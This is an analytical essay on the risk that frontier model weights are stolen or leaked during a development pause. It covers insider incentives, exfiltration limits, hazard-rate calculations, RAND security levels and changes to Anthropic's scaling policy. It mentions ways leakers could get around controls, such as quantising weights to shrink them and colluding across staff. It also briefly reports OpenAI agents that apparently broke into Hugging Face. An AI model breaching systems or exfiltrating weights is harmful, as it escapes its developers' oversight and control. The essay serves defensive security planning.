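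Employees can be fired for even fairly modest disclosures. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for what it described as leaking. He said he had sent three outside researchers a document on safety and security planning for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

A company that refuses to pause should expect more disclosures about its conduct, which may embarrass it or even be useful to the public. A company that pauses is less likely to face such disclosures but perhaps more likely to lose the weights, and it cannot undo that loss. A safety-minded employee might also leak the weights, either to help outside researchers prove that the model is dangerous or because they decide that one reckless company with sole control is worse than several companies with the same model. But opponents of a pause are the greater worry when it comes to theft of the weights.

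The risk of theft or leaks by insiders who oppose a pause does not make refusing to pause safer overall. Releasing a model creates its own dangers, and if a company's staff are bitterly divided, any decision will anger some of them.

### Making a leak harder and less tempting

Reducing the number of people with access is the most dependable remedy because it works whatever an insider's motive. If the purpose of the pause is to make the model safer, however, restricting access can hinder that work, since some of the research requires detailed access to the weights. A developer can often let researchers run experiments on a secure system without letting them copy the file. It must also count everyone who can reach the weights in practice, including administrators and AI agents with powerful credentials, because the official list may be incomplete, as the contractors in the Mythos case showed.

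With two-person approval, a leak requires at least two willing people, unless someone can trick the approver. The following table gives the chance that a group contains enough people willing to leak in a given year, with q at 0.1% in a calm year and 1% in a year when everybody is angry.

| People with access | Mood | At least one willing | At least two willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Calm | 18% | 1.7% |
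| 200 | Angry | 87% | 60% |
| 20 | Calm | 2% | 0.02% |
| 20 | Angry | 18% | 1.7% |

The figures for two people don't account for the difficulty of finding an accomplice without alerting anyone else, which lowers the risk, or for busy approvers who sometimes agree to requests without checking them, which raises it. With 200 people on the access list, two-person approval cuts the risk by about nine-tenths in a calm year, but by less than a third when everyone is angry. With 20 people, it remains effective even when everyone is angry, so a developer should shorten the access list before relying on a second signature. Splitting keys among several people extends the idea of two-person approval.

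Limits on outgoing data protect model weights particularly well because the files are so large. If a model occupies two terabytes and each employee can send out one gigabyte a day, one person would need 2,000 days to copy it. But a leaker can shrink the file. The leaked copy of Miqu was quantised, meaning it stored each number less precisely to save space. Cutting the file to a quarter of its size would reduce the time to 500 days, with some loss of quality, and 20 people working together could then copy it in 25 days. The developer should therefore cap the total data leaving the system as well as each person's share, and stop anyone from leaving the building with a copy on a drive.

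Such limits would hardly have slowed Ding, whose 2,000 pages could fit in a few ordinary emails. Hall needed only one sheet of paper.

Technical controls don't reduce the wish to leak, but a developer can give staff a lawful way to be heard. Those who object to a pause should be able to put their case to the people who can end it, and get an answer with reasons. Those who think the company is being reckless need a similar route, ideally to someone outside its management. Both routes must be safe to use. Bohr was put under FBI surveillance after he took his concerns to the president, which probably would not have encouraged Hall to do the same. OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise it. The company dropped those terms after they became public in 2024.

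Telling staff what would end the pause also helps. Engineers who know which tests the model must pass can work towards them, and are less likely to assume that the model is gone for good. The developer has to weigh this benefit against the risk that thieves learn how long the pause is likely to last.

Pay is easier to change. A company can tie bonuses to safety work or completed tests instead of launches, and let employees sell some shares on fixed dates whether or not a model comes out. The people who have to carry out a pause would then lose less money by it, and a revolt like the one at OpenAI would be less likely. The change might also make an employee with money troubles slightly less open to a bribe, though it would not have stopped Hall or Fuchs, neither of whom spied for money.

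## How theft risk grows with the length of a pause

Guarding weights for many months follows the same arithmetic as trusting them to many employees. Let q be the hazard rate, the chance that someone steals the weights in the next month, given that nobody has done so yet. The weights survive one month with probability 1 − q. If q stays the same, they survive n months with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of a theft at some point in those months is

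1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At an illustrative hazard of 2% a month, the chance of theft is 21.5% over one year and 38.4% over two. (The other hazard rates in the worked examples below are also illustrative.) The second year adds less because there is only a 78.5% chance that the weights haven't already been stolen when it begins.

A developer can also start from the total risk it is willing to accept, R, and work out the highest monthly hazard that keeps within it:

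q = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

| Length of pause | Chance of theft at 2% a month | Highest monthly hazard for a total risk of 5% | Highest monthly hazard for a total risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.9% | 1.70% | 3.45% |
| 6 months | 11.4% | 0.85% | 1.74% |
| 12 months | 21.5% | 0.43% | 0.87% |
| 24 months | 38.4% | 0.21% | 0.44% |

To keep the total risk of theft the same, a pause four times as long needs a monthly risk about a quarter as high. If a company secures its weights well enough to hold the risk to 5% over a six-month pause, then extends the pause to two years without improving its security, the total risk rises to 18.5%. The total risk of an open-ended pause can't be calculated because the pause has no set length, so the developer needs a date by which it will either strengthen its security or reconsider the pause.

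Any claim that a system is secure against some attacker should therefore specify a time period. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, counts a developer as secure if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months. This standard allows a theft risk of about 2.5% a month. If the attacker kept trying and the monthly risk stayed the same, the chance of theft would be 26.5% after a year and 46% after two.

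### What moves the hazard

The hazard will not stay constant for two years. Write h(t) for the hazard at time t. In a very short interval dt, the chance that the weights are still safe shrinks by the fraction h(t)dt. Adding up these reductions over a pause of length T gives the chance of theft:

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The chance of theft by the end of a pause depends only on the total hazard over the pause. If the hazard rises steadily from 1% to 3% a month over 24 months, the total is 0.48 and the chance of theft is 38.1%. The result is the same if the hazard falls steadily from 3% to 1%, but theft tends to happen earlier. After the first year, the chance of theft is 16.5% with the rising hazard and 25.9% with the falling one.

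The hazard tends to rise during a pause because attackers need time to prepare. In the RAND categories that Dean uses, a standard operation by a leading intelligence service can take a year and cost up to $10 million, and a top-priority one can last several years and cost up to $1 billion. If a service starts only when it hears of the pause, it may pose little danger for the first few months, and a short pause could end before it is ready. A service that already has a foothold in the company's network does not have to wait.

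Attackers' tools also improve during a long pause. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers had GLM 5.3 study Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, so a thief can get this kind of help without a stolen model. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) found that attackers had made more use of AI than defenders, especially in attacks that target people. That was a year before Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to Mythos, so the balance may have shifted.

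Defenders reduce the hazard quickly at first and then slowly. A company can fairly soon cut the fast internet connections out of its data centres, which Dean treats as the main step towards stopping criminals and insiders. Dean estimates that protecting against the most capable states would then take about 12 months, even for a top-priority government effort.

Finally, the model loses value as rivals catch up, so attackers have less reason to keep trying. This may happen before the defences are finished. If rivals are seven months behind and the strongest security takes twelve months to build, the developer will finish it five months after rivals have matched the model.

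### When nobody knows the hazard

A developer that is unsure of its hazard will overestimate the risk if it puts its average guess into the formula. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5% a month. The average is 2%, which gives a 24-month risk of 38.4%. But the risk is 11.3% at the lower hazard and 57.5% at the higher one, and the average of those is 34.4%. This figure is lower because a high hazard makes repeated thefts more likely, and a second theft of the same file doesn't add to the chance of losing it at least once.

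This offers little reassurance to the developer, whose actual risk of theft is either much lower or much higher than 34.4%. It would benefit greatly from finding out which, for example by paying outside experts to try to steal the weights.

A year with no detected theft is much less informative than such a test. If the developer would certainly notice a theft, that year raises the probability of the lower hazard from 50% to only 59%. If it would notice half of all thefts, the probability rises to 54%, and there is an 11% chance that someone already has the weights. If it would notice one theft in five, that chance is 17%.

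Intelligence agencies have failed to notice large thefts. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen at least 180 gigabytes of data, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, from the network where the agency developed its hacking tools. The theft took place in spring 2016, and the agency discovered it a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. The agency did not monitor what users did on the network, and users shared administrator passwords. If the thief had given the data to a foreign state that kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

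The National Security Agency knew some of its hacking tools were exposed but misjudged the risk. According to Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), investigators thought an operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer around 2013 and Russian hackers had found them. The operative admitted the mistake soon afterwards. The agency set its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, found no such use, and did not warn the makers of the vulnerable products. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools. Lawfare's *The NSA's Hubris and the Shadow Brokers 0-day* criticised the agency for waiting for evidence of use before acting.

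*Buckeye*, by the security company Symantec, traces attacks from March 2016 onwards to an espionage group that had its own version of a tool the Shadow Brokers released only in April 2017. Symantec thought the group had most likely rebuilt the tool from captured network traffic, so this may not have been a theft. At least three years passed before the public learned that the group had the tool.

Stolen weights would be harder to detect than stolen hacking tools, because a thief can run a model unseen on their own machines, while a hacking tool has to access someone else's computer and can leave traces there. Dean's scenario assumes that the American government would learn of a Chinese theft within a month. That looks optimistic, given that the CIA took a year to discover that its hacking tools had been stolen.

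### Weighting theft by the remaining lead

A theft on the first day of a pause does more damage than one a year later, when rivals may have built something as good. One way to measure the damage is by the development time that the thief saves. If the model starts with a lead of L months and the developer does not improve it, a theft in month t saves a rival roughly L − t months, and nothing once the lead has gone. The expected loss over a pause of n months is the sum, for each month from 1 to n, of

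q(1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹ × max(L − t, 0)

The first part is the chance that the theft happens in month t and no earlier. The second is what it costs.

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to the research group Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The table uses those leads with the illustrative hazard of 2%.

| Lead at the start | Chance of theft before rivals catch up | Expected loss of lead |
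|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7.8% | 0.12 months (about 4 days) |
| 7 months | 13.2% | 0.41 months (about 12 days) |
| 14 months | 24.6% | 1.68 months (about 51 days) |

Doubling the lead roughly quadruples the expected loss, because a thief has twice as many months to steal the model and saves about twice as much time by stealing it. So a developer far ahead of its rivals has much more reason to worry about theft than one slightly ahead.

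With a lead of seven months, about 73% of the expected loss comes from theft in the first three months. Extending the pause from seven to 24 months raises the chance of theft from 13.2% to 38.4%, but adds nothing to the expected loss. A developer should therefore strengthen its security before announcing a pause. If it instead spends the six months after the announcement improving its defences, theft will be most likely when the weights are worth most.

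The length of the lead is uncertain. In June 2026 David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, Axios reported. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told the same outlet that China might have very good models that nobody outside had seen. Estimates also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models that anyone can download with the best closed ones, and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, so the longer gap may be more accurate.

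These gaps also come from a period when rivals could distil most leading models, so a withheld model might keep its lead for longer. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, forecasters at Sentinel expected an open model of similar ability by mid-December on average, a lead of about eight months, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 by March 2027, about nine months after that model's release, and named the supply of chips as the most likely obstacle.

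For some dangers, such as hacking, the right measure is how long defenders have before criminals can get an equivalent model, not the gap between American and Chinese developers. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this preparation time. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A theft in the first month of a pause could take away most of that time, while a theft in the eighth would probably take away none because open models would already have caught up.

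Measuring the harm in months can also understate it if the stolen model can speed up AI research, since Dean expects a lead in automated research to compound. A theft late in the lead could then still be very harmful, and the expected loss would level off less clearly.

### When another month stops being worth it

A pause is meant to buy something, usually time to make the model safer or to let others prepare for it. Let b be the value of one more month of this, after subtracting ordinary costs such as lost sales. Let D be the harm from a theft at that point, h the monthly hazard if the pause continues, and h′ the hazard if it ends. Another month is worth b − hD to the developer, while ending the pause is worth −h′D, since the company will still have weights to protect. Continuing for that month is better if

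b > (h − h′) × D

The risk of theft counts against a pause only to the extent that the pause increases it. If the developer moves the weights into isolated storage, the risk may be lower during the pause than it would be without one, and in that case it is a reason to keep the pause going.

Suppose instead that pausing adds two percentage points to the monthly hazard, the lead is seven months, and a theft does 10 units of harm for every month of lead that remains. The expected harm from the added theft risk is then 1.2 units in the first month and falls by 0.2 each month, reaching zero in the seventh. If safety work is worth 3 units in the first month and half as much in each month that follows, the pause should end after two months, because the third month's work is worth only 0.75 units, less than that month's expected harm of 0.8.

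The rule can mislead if safety work keeps its value. At a steady 1 unit a month, the first month fails the test because 1 is less than 1.2. But the whole seven-month pause gains 7 units and loses 4.2, so a developer that judged each month separately would wrongly refuse to start. The developer also needs to compare pauses of different lengths.

If the extra hazard doubles to four points, the expected loss over the seven months rises to 8.4 units, and the pause is no longer worth starting. But a developer that has already gone two months without a theft should continue, because the remaining five months would bring 5 units of benefit and an expected loss of only 4. The risk of theft is therefore usually a stronger argument against starting a badly protected pause than for ending one early. The exceptions are when the hazard rises faster than the lead shrinks, perhaps because the company has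 found signs of an intruder, and when safety work has stopped producing results.

### One model for two years, or a series of models

One objection is that a developer that never pauses also holds valuable weights and may have even more to lose. Suppose it releases a new model every four months, each seven months ahead of its rivals at launch. A theft in the first month after a launch saves a rival six months, and thefts in the next three months save five, four and three, for an average of 4.5. If the risk of theft is 2% a month, the expected number of thefts over two years is 0.48, counting repeats, and the expected loss is about 2.2 months of lead. A developer that holds one model for two years has an expected loss of 0.41 months. Its monthly risk would have to be between 12% and 13%, more than six times as high, for it to lose as much.

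This comparison makes the pause look better than it is. The paused developer loses less to theft only because its rivals will catch up within seven months anyway, without stealing anything. A developer that keeps going can also recover from a theft, because its next model arrives, on average, about a month and a half later and puts it ahead again. If someone steals the paused developer's model, the thief stays level with it for as long as the pause lasts.

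Which position is better depends on what the developer fears. If it mainly wants to stay ahead of a hostile state, a series of models protects it better, because each stolen copy soon falls behind. If it worries about a particular capability reaching anyone at all, building a better model does not help, because a stolen model that can break into power stations remains dangerous. The series also keeps adding more capable models to guard, and an intruder who stays hidden in the network could take several.

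A developer can also withhold one model while training the next, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and its successor. Withholding the model gives others a motive to steal it, and continued training maintains the developer's lead. By these calculations, this is the most exposed position, unless the company stores the withheld model separately from the machines it uses for new work.

### Looking for a realistic hazard

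Nobody has measured how the risk of theft or leaks grows while an AI model is withheld, so any estimate has to rely on data about other secrets. Governments and security companies keep stockpiles of zero-days, undisclosed software flaws that lose their value when someone else finds or fixes them. A 2017 RAND study of 207 attack programs based on such flaws found that the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, and that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year, or 0.5% a month. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* discusses what the study meant for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the American government uses to decide whether to disclose the flaws it knows about.

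Others found much faster decay. Brown, of the security company Exodus, put the average life closer to one year in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* describes a study in which at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of flaws within a year, or 1.3% to 1.8% a month. For Android flaws, the share was 13.9% after 60 days, 19% after 90 and just above 21% after 120. The monthly rate fell from about 7% to about 3%, probably because people found the easy flaws first. A group of AI companies might show the same pattern, with the worst protected losing their weights early.

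These figures are a poor guide to the risk of theft, because finding a flaw independently is more like building a rival model than stealing one. They are more relevant to estimates of the lead, but Epoch AI's direct comparisons of models are more useful there. The long average life that RAND found for hidden flaws does matter for theft. An intelligence service that knows of a flaw in a developer's systems might be able to use it for years, so the developer cannot count on outlasting the threat. AI may also be changing how long flaws stay hidden, since Mythos found thousands of old ones in its first weeks.

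The NSA and CIA cases are closer comparisons because people took the secrets. The NSA had used EternalBlue, its best-known lost tool, for more than five years before someone stole and published it, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). If, for illustration, each agency had held such tools for ten years and suffered one loss, that would be two losses in 240 months, or about 0.8% a month. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. The estimate is also biased upward, because these agencies are famous examples due to their losses, and downward, because it omits losses that stayed secret.

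The agencies also had to send their tools out to use them, which is how the NSA seems to have lost some of its own, whereas a developer does not have to send a withheld model anywhere. The CIA case gives another reason for optimism. The agency kept the finished versions of its tools in a folder called Gold, and the CIA task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. The weights of a frontier model are about as large.

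Some forecasts directly address the theft or leak of model weights. In late 2024, six forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gave a median 65% chance that someone would steal or leak the weights of a frontier laboratory's model before 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 1.7% a month for the whole industry. In May 2026, the price on Manifold's play-money market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* implied a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a theft by hacking before 2027. That is about 7% a month for the four together, or 1.9% each.

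The Manifold question is narrower because it requires both a hack and an announcement, yet its implied rate is four times as high. Expectations may have risen in the meantime, but small groups of forecasters are also unreliable. In comments posted with two bets against a theft, the estimates were about 25% when the market price was near 54%, and 18% when it was near 41%. Another Manifold question, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, stood at 50%, but it had only three traders, so that figure is hardly evidence.

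Some forecasters have also considered theft by AI agents. Metaculus asked whether there would be confirmation before 2027 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had copied any of OpenAI's weights, and 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%.

Security professionals appear more worried than most of these numbers suggest. In anonymous polls at workshops, Dean found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. In Dean's own scenario, China does so in early 2027. The scenario also assumes that about 0.5% of the roughly 1,000 employees with broad access to a leading company's research secrets are passing them to the other side, rising to 1% in 2026. Dean based the starting figure on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. People there were guarding methods and designs rather than multi-terabyte files, so the figure is a better guide to the loss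 of research secrets than to the loss of weights.

A Manifold trader observed in 2026 that no major laboratory had had a documented weight theft in the two and a half years since the market opened. That is only 120 months of combined exposure for the four companies the market covers. Even if every theft became public, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 9% at a hazard of 2% a month, 30% at 1%, and 55% at 0.5%. The record therefore favours the lower figures but doesn't rule out 2%. It provides very little evidence about the hazard during a pause, because in almost all of those months the companies were operating normally and rivals could buy access to their models or distil them.

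## How much security a pause requires

RAND's security levels describe which attackers a system should be able to stop. A developer planning a pause also needs to know how likely those attackers are to get the weights before the pause ends, and RAND gives no figure for that.

RAND writes that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the operations named at each level. It uses weaker wording for SL5, writing that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states. None of these definitions includes a time limit or a number of attempts.

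RAND's experts scored how likely a single operation was to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack, and RAND warns that the combined chance is higher if there are many operations. But an attack counted as a success if it only brought the thief closer to the weights, and most of the scores are for a victim with only basic security, so nobody can convert them into a chance of theft.

Suppose "can likely thwart" means each operation independently fails 90% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 10% for one operation, 27% for three and 65% for ten. If a pause attracts ten operations instead of three, the risk more than doubles even though the security level stays the same. Attempts may well be frequent at SL4, since RAND says the leading states can each carry out more than 100 operations of that standard a year, though that figure covers all their targets combined.

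### The argument over "state-proof" security

In an online exchange about RAND's security levels, one participant defined "state-proof" security as an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. The participant thought SL5 roughly matched this.

The definition allows a risk of about 0.4% to 0.9% a month, compared with 2.5% under the two-month standard in the AI 2027 supplement. If each operation has a 10% chance of success, that limit allows only one or two operations in two years. A number that low is plausible for the largest operations, which can occupy the equivalent of 1,000 experts for years, but not for routine ones.

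A critic who had worked in formal security replied that nobody could provide such protection. At first the critic took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three most important goals, alongside its own survival, and said the only defence against that was not to create the target. The other participant explained that the phrase meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year. The critic still did not think anyone could reasonably expect to protect a file in use against such an attack for two years.

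One of the critic's reasons was that RAND had left out some standard spying techniques. Another was that documents that define security levels tend to treat security as enforcing a policy, and even perfect enforcement does not help if the policy has gaps. The most important was that companies would never adopt the strictest measures. In the critic's experience, organisations that heard what real protection required refused, then put in something much weaker and called it equivalent. RAND's list for SL5 includes a "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", which the critic saw as the start of that process.

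Neither participant offered data, but RAND's experts were just as divided. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The critic's final objection also applies to a file in use. A developer that stops using the model avoids part of the problem, but thieves could still target the isolated file for two years.

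### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND's lists cover storage, staff, buildings, suppliers and testing, because strong protection against one route of attack does not make up for weak protection against another.

At SL3, the company keeps every copy of the weights on a limited number of dedicated machines. Staff use the model through software that makes the weights difficult to copy, and sensitive operations require approval from more than one person. Guards search the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices. The company runs a programme to detect insider threats, sets traps for intruders, and gives an elite outside team its designs and code to help them try to break in. Its suppliers need equally strong security.

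RAND assumes an SL3 attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or knowledge of a flaw nobody else has found. The company therefore needs at least two independent layers of security, and its main task is to reduce the attack surface.

At SL4, the company isolates the storage of the weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and installs specialised equipment at every connection to the outside. It no longer relies on software or ordinary hardware at the most critical points. It also needs confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them. In 2024, RAND considered this a promising next step but not yet ready for production.

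At SL4, the company also bans personal devices near the weights, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and vets its investors. It needs security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies and can find unknown software flaws on their own. RAND asks for four independent security layers because a state may know of many such flaws at once.

SL5 requires eight layers of security. The model's weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users, and nobody may handle them unsupervised. The company writes its own software and makes its own hardware, or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. It provides personal protection for executives and key staff. If an urgent fault stops the system, engineers may not connect an outside device to fix it.

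RAND thought in 2024 that developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritised them. These included centralising the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and preparing for insider threats, so they cover much of SL3. RAND gave no separate estimate for SL4, but suggested that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years, until about 2029. The AI 2027 supplement's estimate of 12 months assumed a top-priority government effort.

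RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Intelligence agencies know which attacks their foreign counterparts have used. Many of RAND's interviewees said most of the largest state operations they knew of had never become public, so a company working only from published cases would underestimate its opponents.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

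On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

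Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders may miss defences that a company keeps secret. They may also miss weaknesses, as Anthropic itself did when it overlooked the risk from its suppliers' platforms. A company rated "just below SL3" may be less safe than the rating suggests, because it could meet nearly every requirement and still lose the weights through the one it missed.

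The objection matters much less for state attackers, because Anthropic's August 2026 risk report already put states out of scope if they combine several previously unknown flaws in one attack. According to rud.is, the report also excluded sophisticated insiders. Both exclusions apply to ASL-3, one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which do not correspond to RAND's levels despite the similar name. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats in general, so excluding sophisticated insiders is some reason to think Anthropic falls short of it.

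The August report names ten controls on access to the weights:

- limits on how fast data can leave the network
- approval by two people for access to weights
- a rule that machines run only approved programs
- physical security keys for logging in
- checks that each device has permission to connect
- restrictions on where staff may store data in the cloud
- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts
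- division of the network into separate parts
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved locations.

Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. Hiding weak points from attackers makes sense, but it keeps outsiders from judging how well the list works in practice.

Some of these controls go beyond SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on how companies protect their internal models, notes that allowing only approved programs is an SL4 measure. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data also move toward SL4, but Anthropic enforced them through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. The essay put the leading developers at roughly SL3 overall, slightly higher than the December reviews did.

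More than two years after RAND published its recommendations, the two companies had still not clearly reached SL3. Technical difficulty is probably not the main reason, since RAND thought most of the urgent work would take about a year. Both companies have grown quickly, which gives them more to protect, and better security would slow them down. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen said the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can access. She wanted the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "could do a lot more" and that the law should require it.

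### How Anthropic changed its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, once made security a condition for building more powerful models. In the October 2024 version, the company kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, including safeguards against theft. It would have to wait if its security fell short of what a model required.

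Anthropic later narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. According to the change log in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Later that month it activated ASL-3 for the first time, when it launched Claude Opus 4.

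In explaining the change, Anthropic said its main concern was that many people might use an unguarded model to make biological or chemical weapons. It thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to the risk.

That reasoning works much better for a model on sale than for a withheld one. If the public has no access to a model, outsiders cannot jailbreak it, and a weight leak becomes the main way for many people to get it. A developer that pauses therefore cannot simply keep a security standard designed for models on sale.

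In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3 separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the industry should do, and SL4 was in the second group. Anthropic recommended security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help produce new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. It said it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

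Anthropic promised to keep its own models' protections against the weapons risk at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promised to complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also said it would publish a roadmap of safety goals and report its progress, but it described the goals as public but not as hard commitments.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that paused while others continued might make things worse. It wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

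This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but a weaker one against a firm promise to reach SL4. Stronger security at one company protects that company's weights whatever its rivals do. It also slows development, so a company that tightened its security alone might still fall behind. That gives companies a competitive reason to avoid the promise, which the government could address by imposing the same requirement on all of them.

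More broadly, the blogger thezvi criticizes how readily companies change their safety policies. These policies began as advance commitments to take certain actions if a model gained certain capabilities. He now expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is imminent, and thinks companies should be willing to make some real sacrifices to keep their word. He also says that both Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about what to release.

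Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic will still delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it would be part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

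The remaining commitment therefore applies to a leader that may already have trained its model. If Anthropic paused because its security was below SL4, it would begin the pause with weights it could not yet protect from theft by states. Letting the delay end when Anthropic loses its lead limits this problem, since a theft would then save rivals little time.

Version 3 also suggests how a joint pause could require less security. Anthropic says developers bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. They would still need to stop criminals, insiders and states outside the agreement, and they would have to trust that no member was secretly cheating.

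### What a pause makes easier

RAND considers five settings in which a company must protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, service to the public, and copies that other organisations run. A developer that withholds a model from outsiders avoids the last two. If it allows only safety research, only the research setting remains. If it puts the model in storage, it has to protect a file and the keys to it rather than a working system.

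Storing a model avoids the most difficult part of SL5, which is protecting the weights while people use the model. RAND said developers needed more research before they could serve a model at that security level, and it proposed new hardware that would answer users' questions without exposing the weights. A stored model does not need this hardware because it has no users.

RAND's experts disagreed most about security measures that would harm productivity. Some wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others thought they would severely disrupt legitimate work. Storing a model also avoids many of these disagreements, because the developer can apply both measures without slowing anyone down.

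Most pauses will fall somewhere in between, because the company is holding the model back to make it safer, and researchers need to run it, retrain it and examine its internal workings to do that. The company can keep this work on one isolated cluster, as RAND recommends, but the researchers will lose some of the tools and computing power they are used to.

The developer also has to find every copy of the model, including its variants. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes variants that companies keep for internal use, such as models without safeguards and models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Some companies also train versions to be as dangerous as possible, to learn what a malicious user could achieve. A company may never formally assess some of these variants. Any of them could be at least as useful to a thief as the main model, and moving the main model to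 a vault doesn't protect the others.

The essay proposes stronger security for internal models more dangerous than the best one on sale, with a minimum close to SL4. This would suit a pause well, since a company can protect one model much sooner than it can rebuild all its systems. OpenAI already accepts part of this principle in its safety framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its highest category of danger, whether or not the company releases them. According to the essay, the details are vague or missing, and the rule would not cover a model more dangerous than those on sale but still below that category.

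Anthropic has also protected some models more strongly than others. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from February lists ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6 and ASL-2 protections for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Giving a withheld model its own, higher level of protection would extend that practice.

### What it makes harder

Because a theft does most harm early in a pause, the developer needs its defences in place from the start. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next, but a company that needs several levels within a few years should start early on the measures that take longest. A developer preparing for a pause should start them before the model exists, because it could not rebuild a data centre in the first week of the pause.

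Unchanged defences can also fall on RAND's scale, because AI is making weaker attackers stronger. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. If that continued, measured capability would rise at least eightfold during a year-long pause. Defences that met SL4 at the start might by the end stop only the attackers that SL3 was meant for.

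The essay also says that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and confirmation of a working attack has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A developer that keeps using a withheld model must therefore fix each new flaw in its systems almost immediately throughout the pause. Isolated storage gives the developer more time for repairs because an attacker must first gain access to the isolated system.

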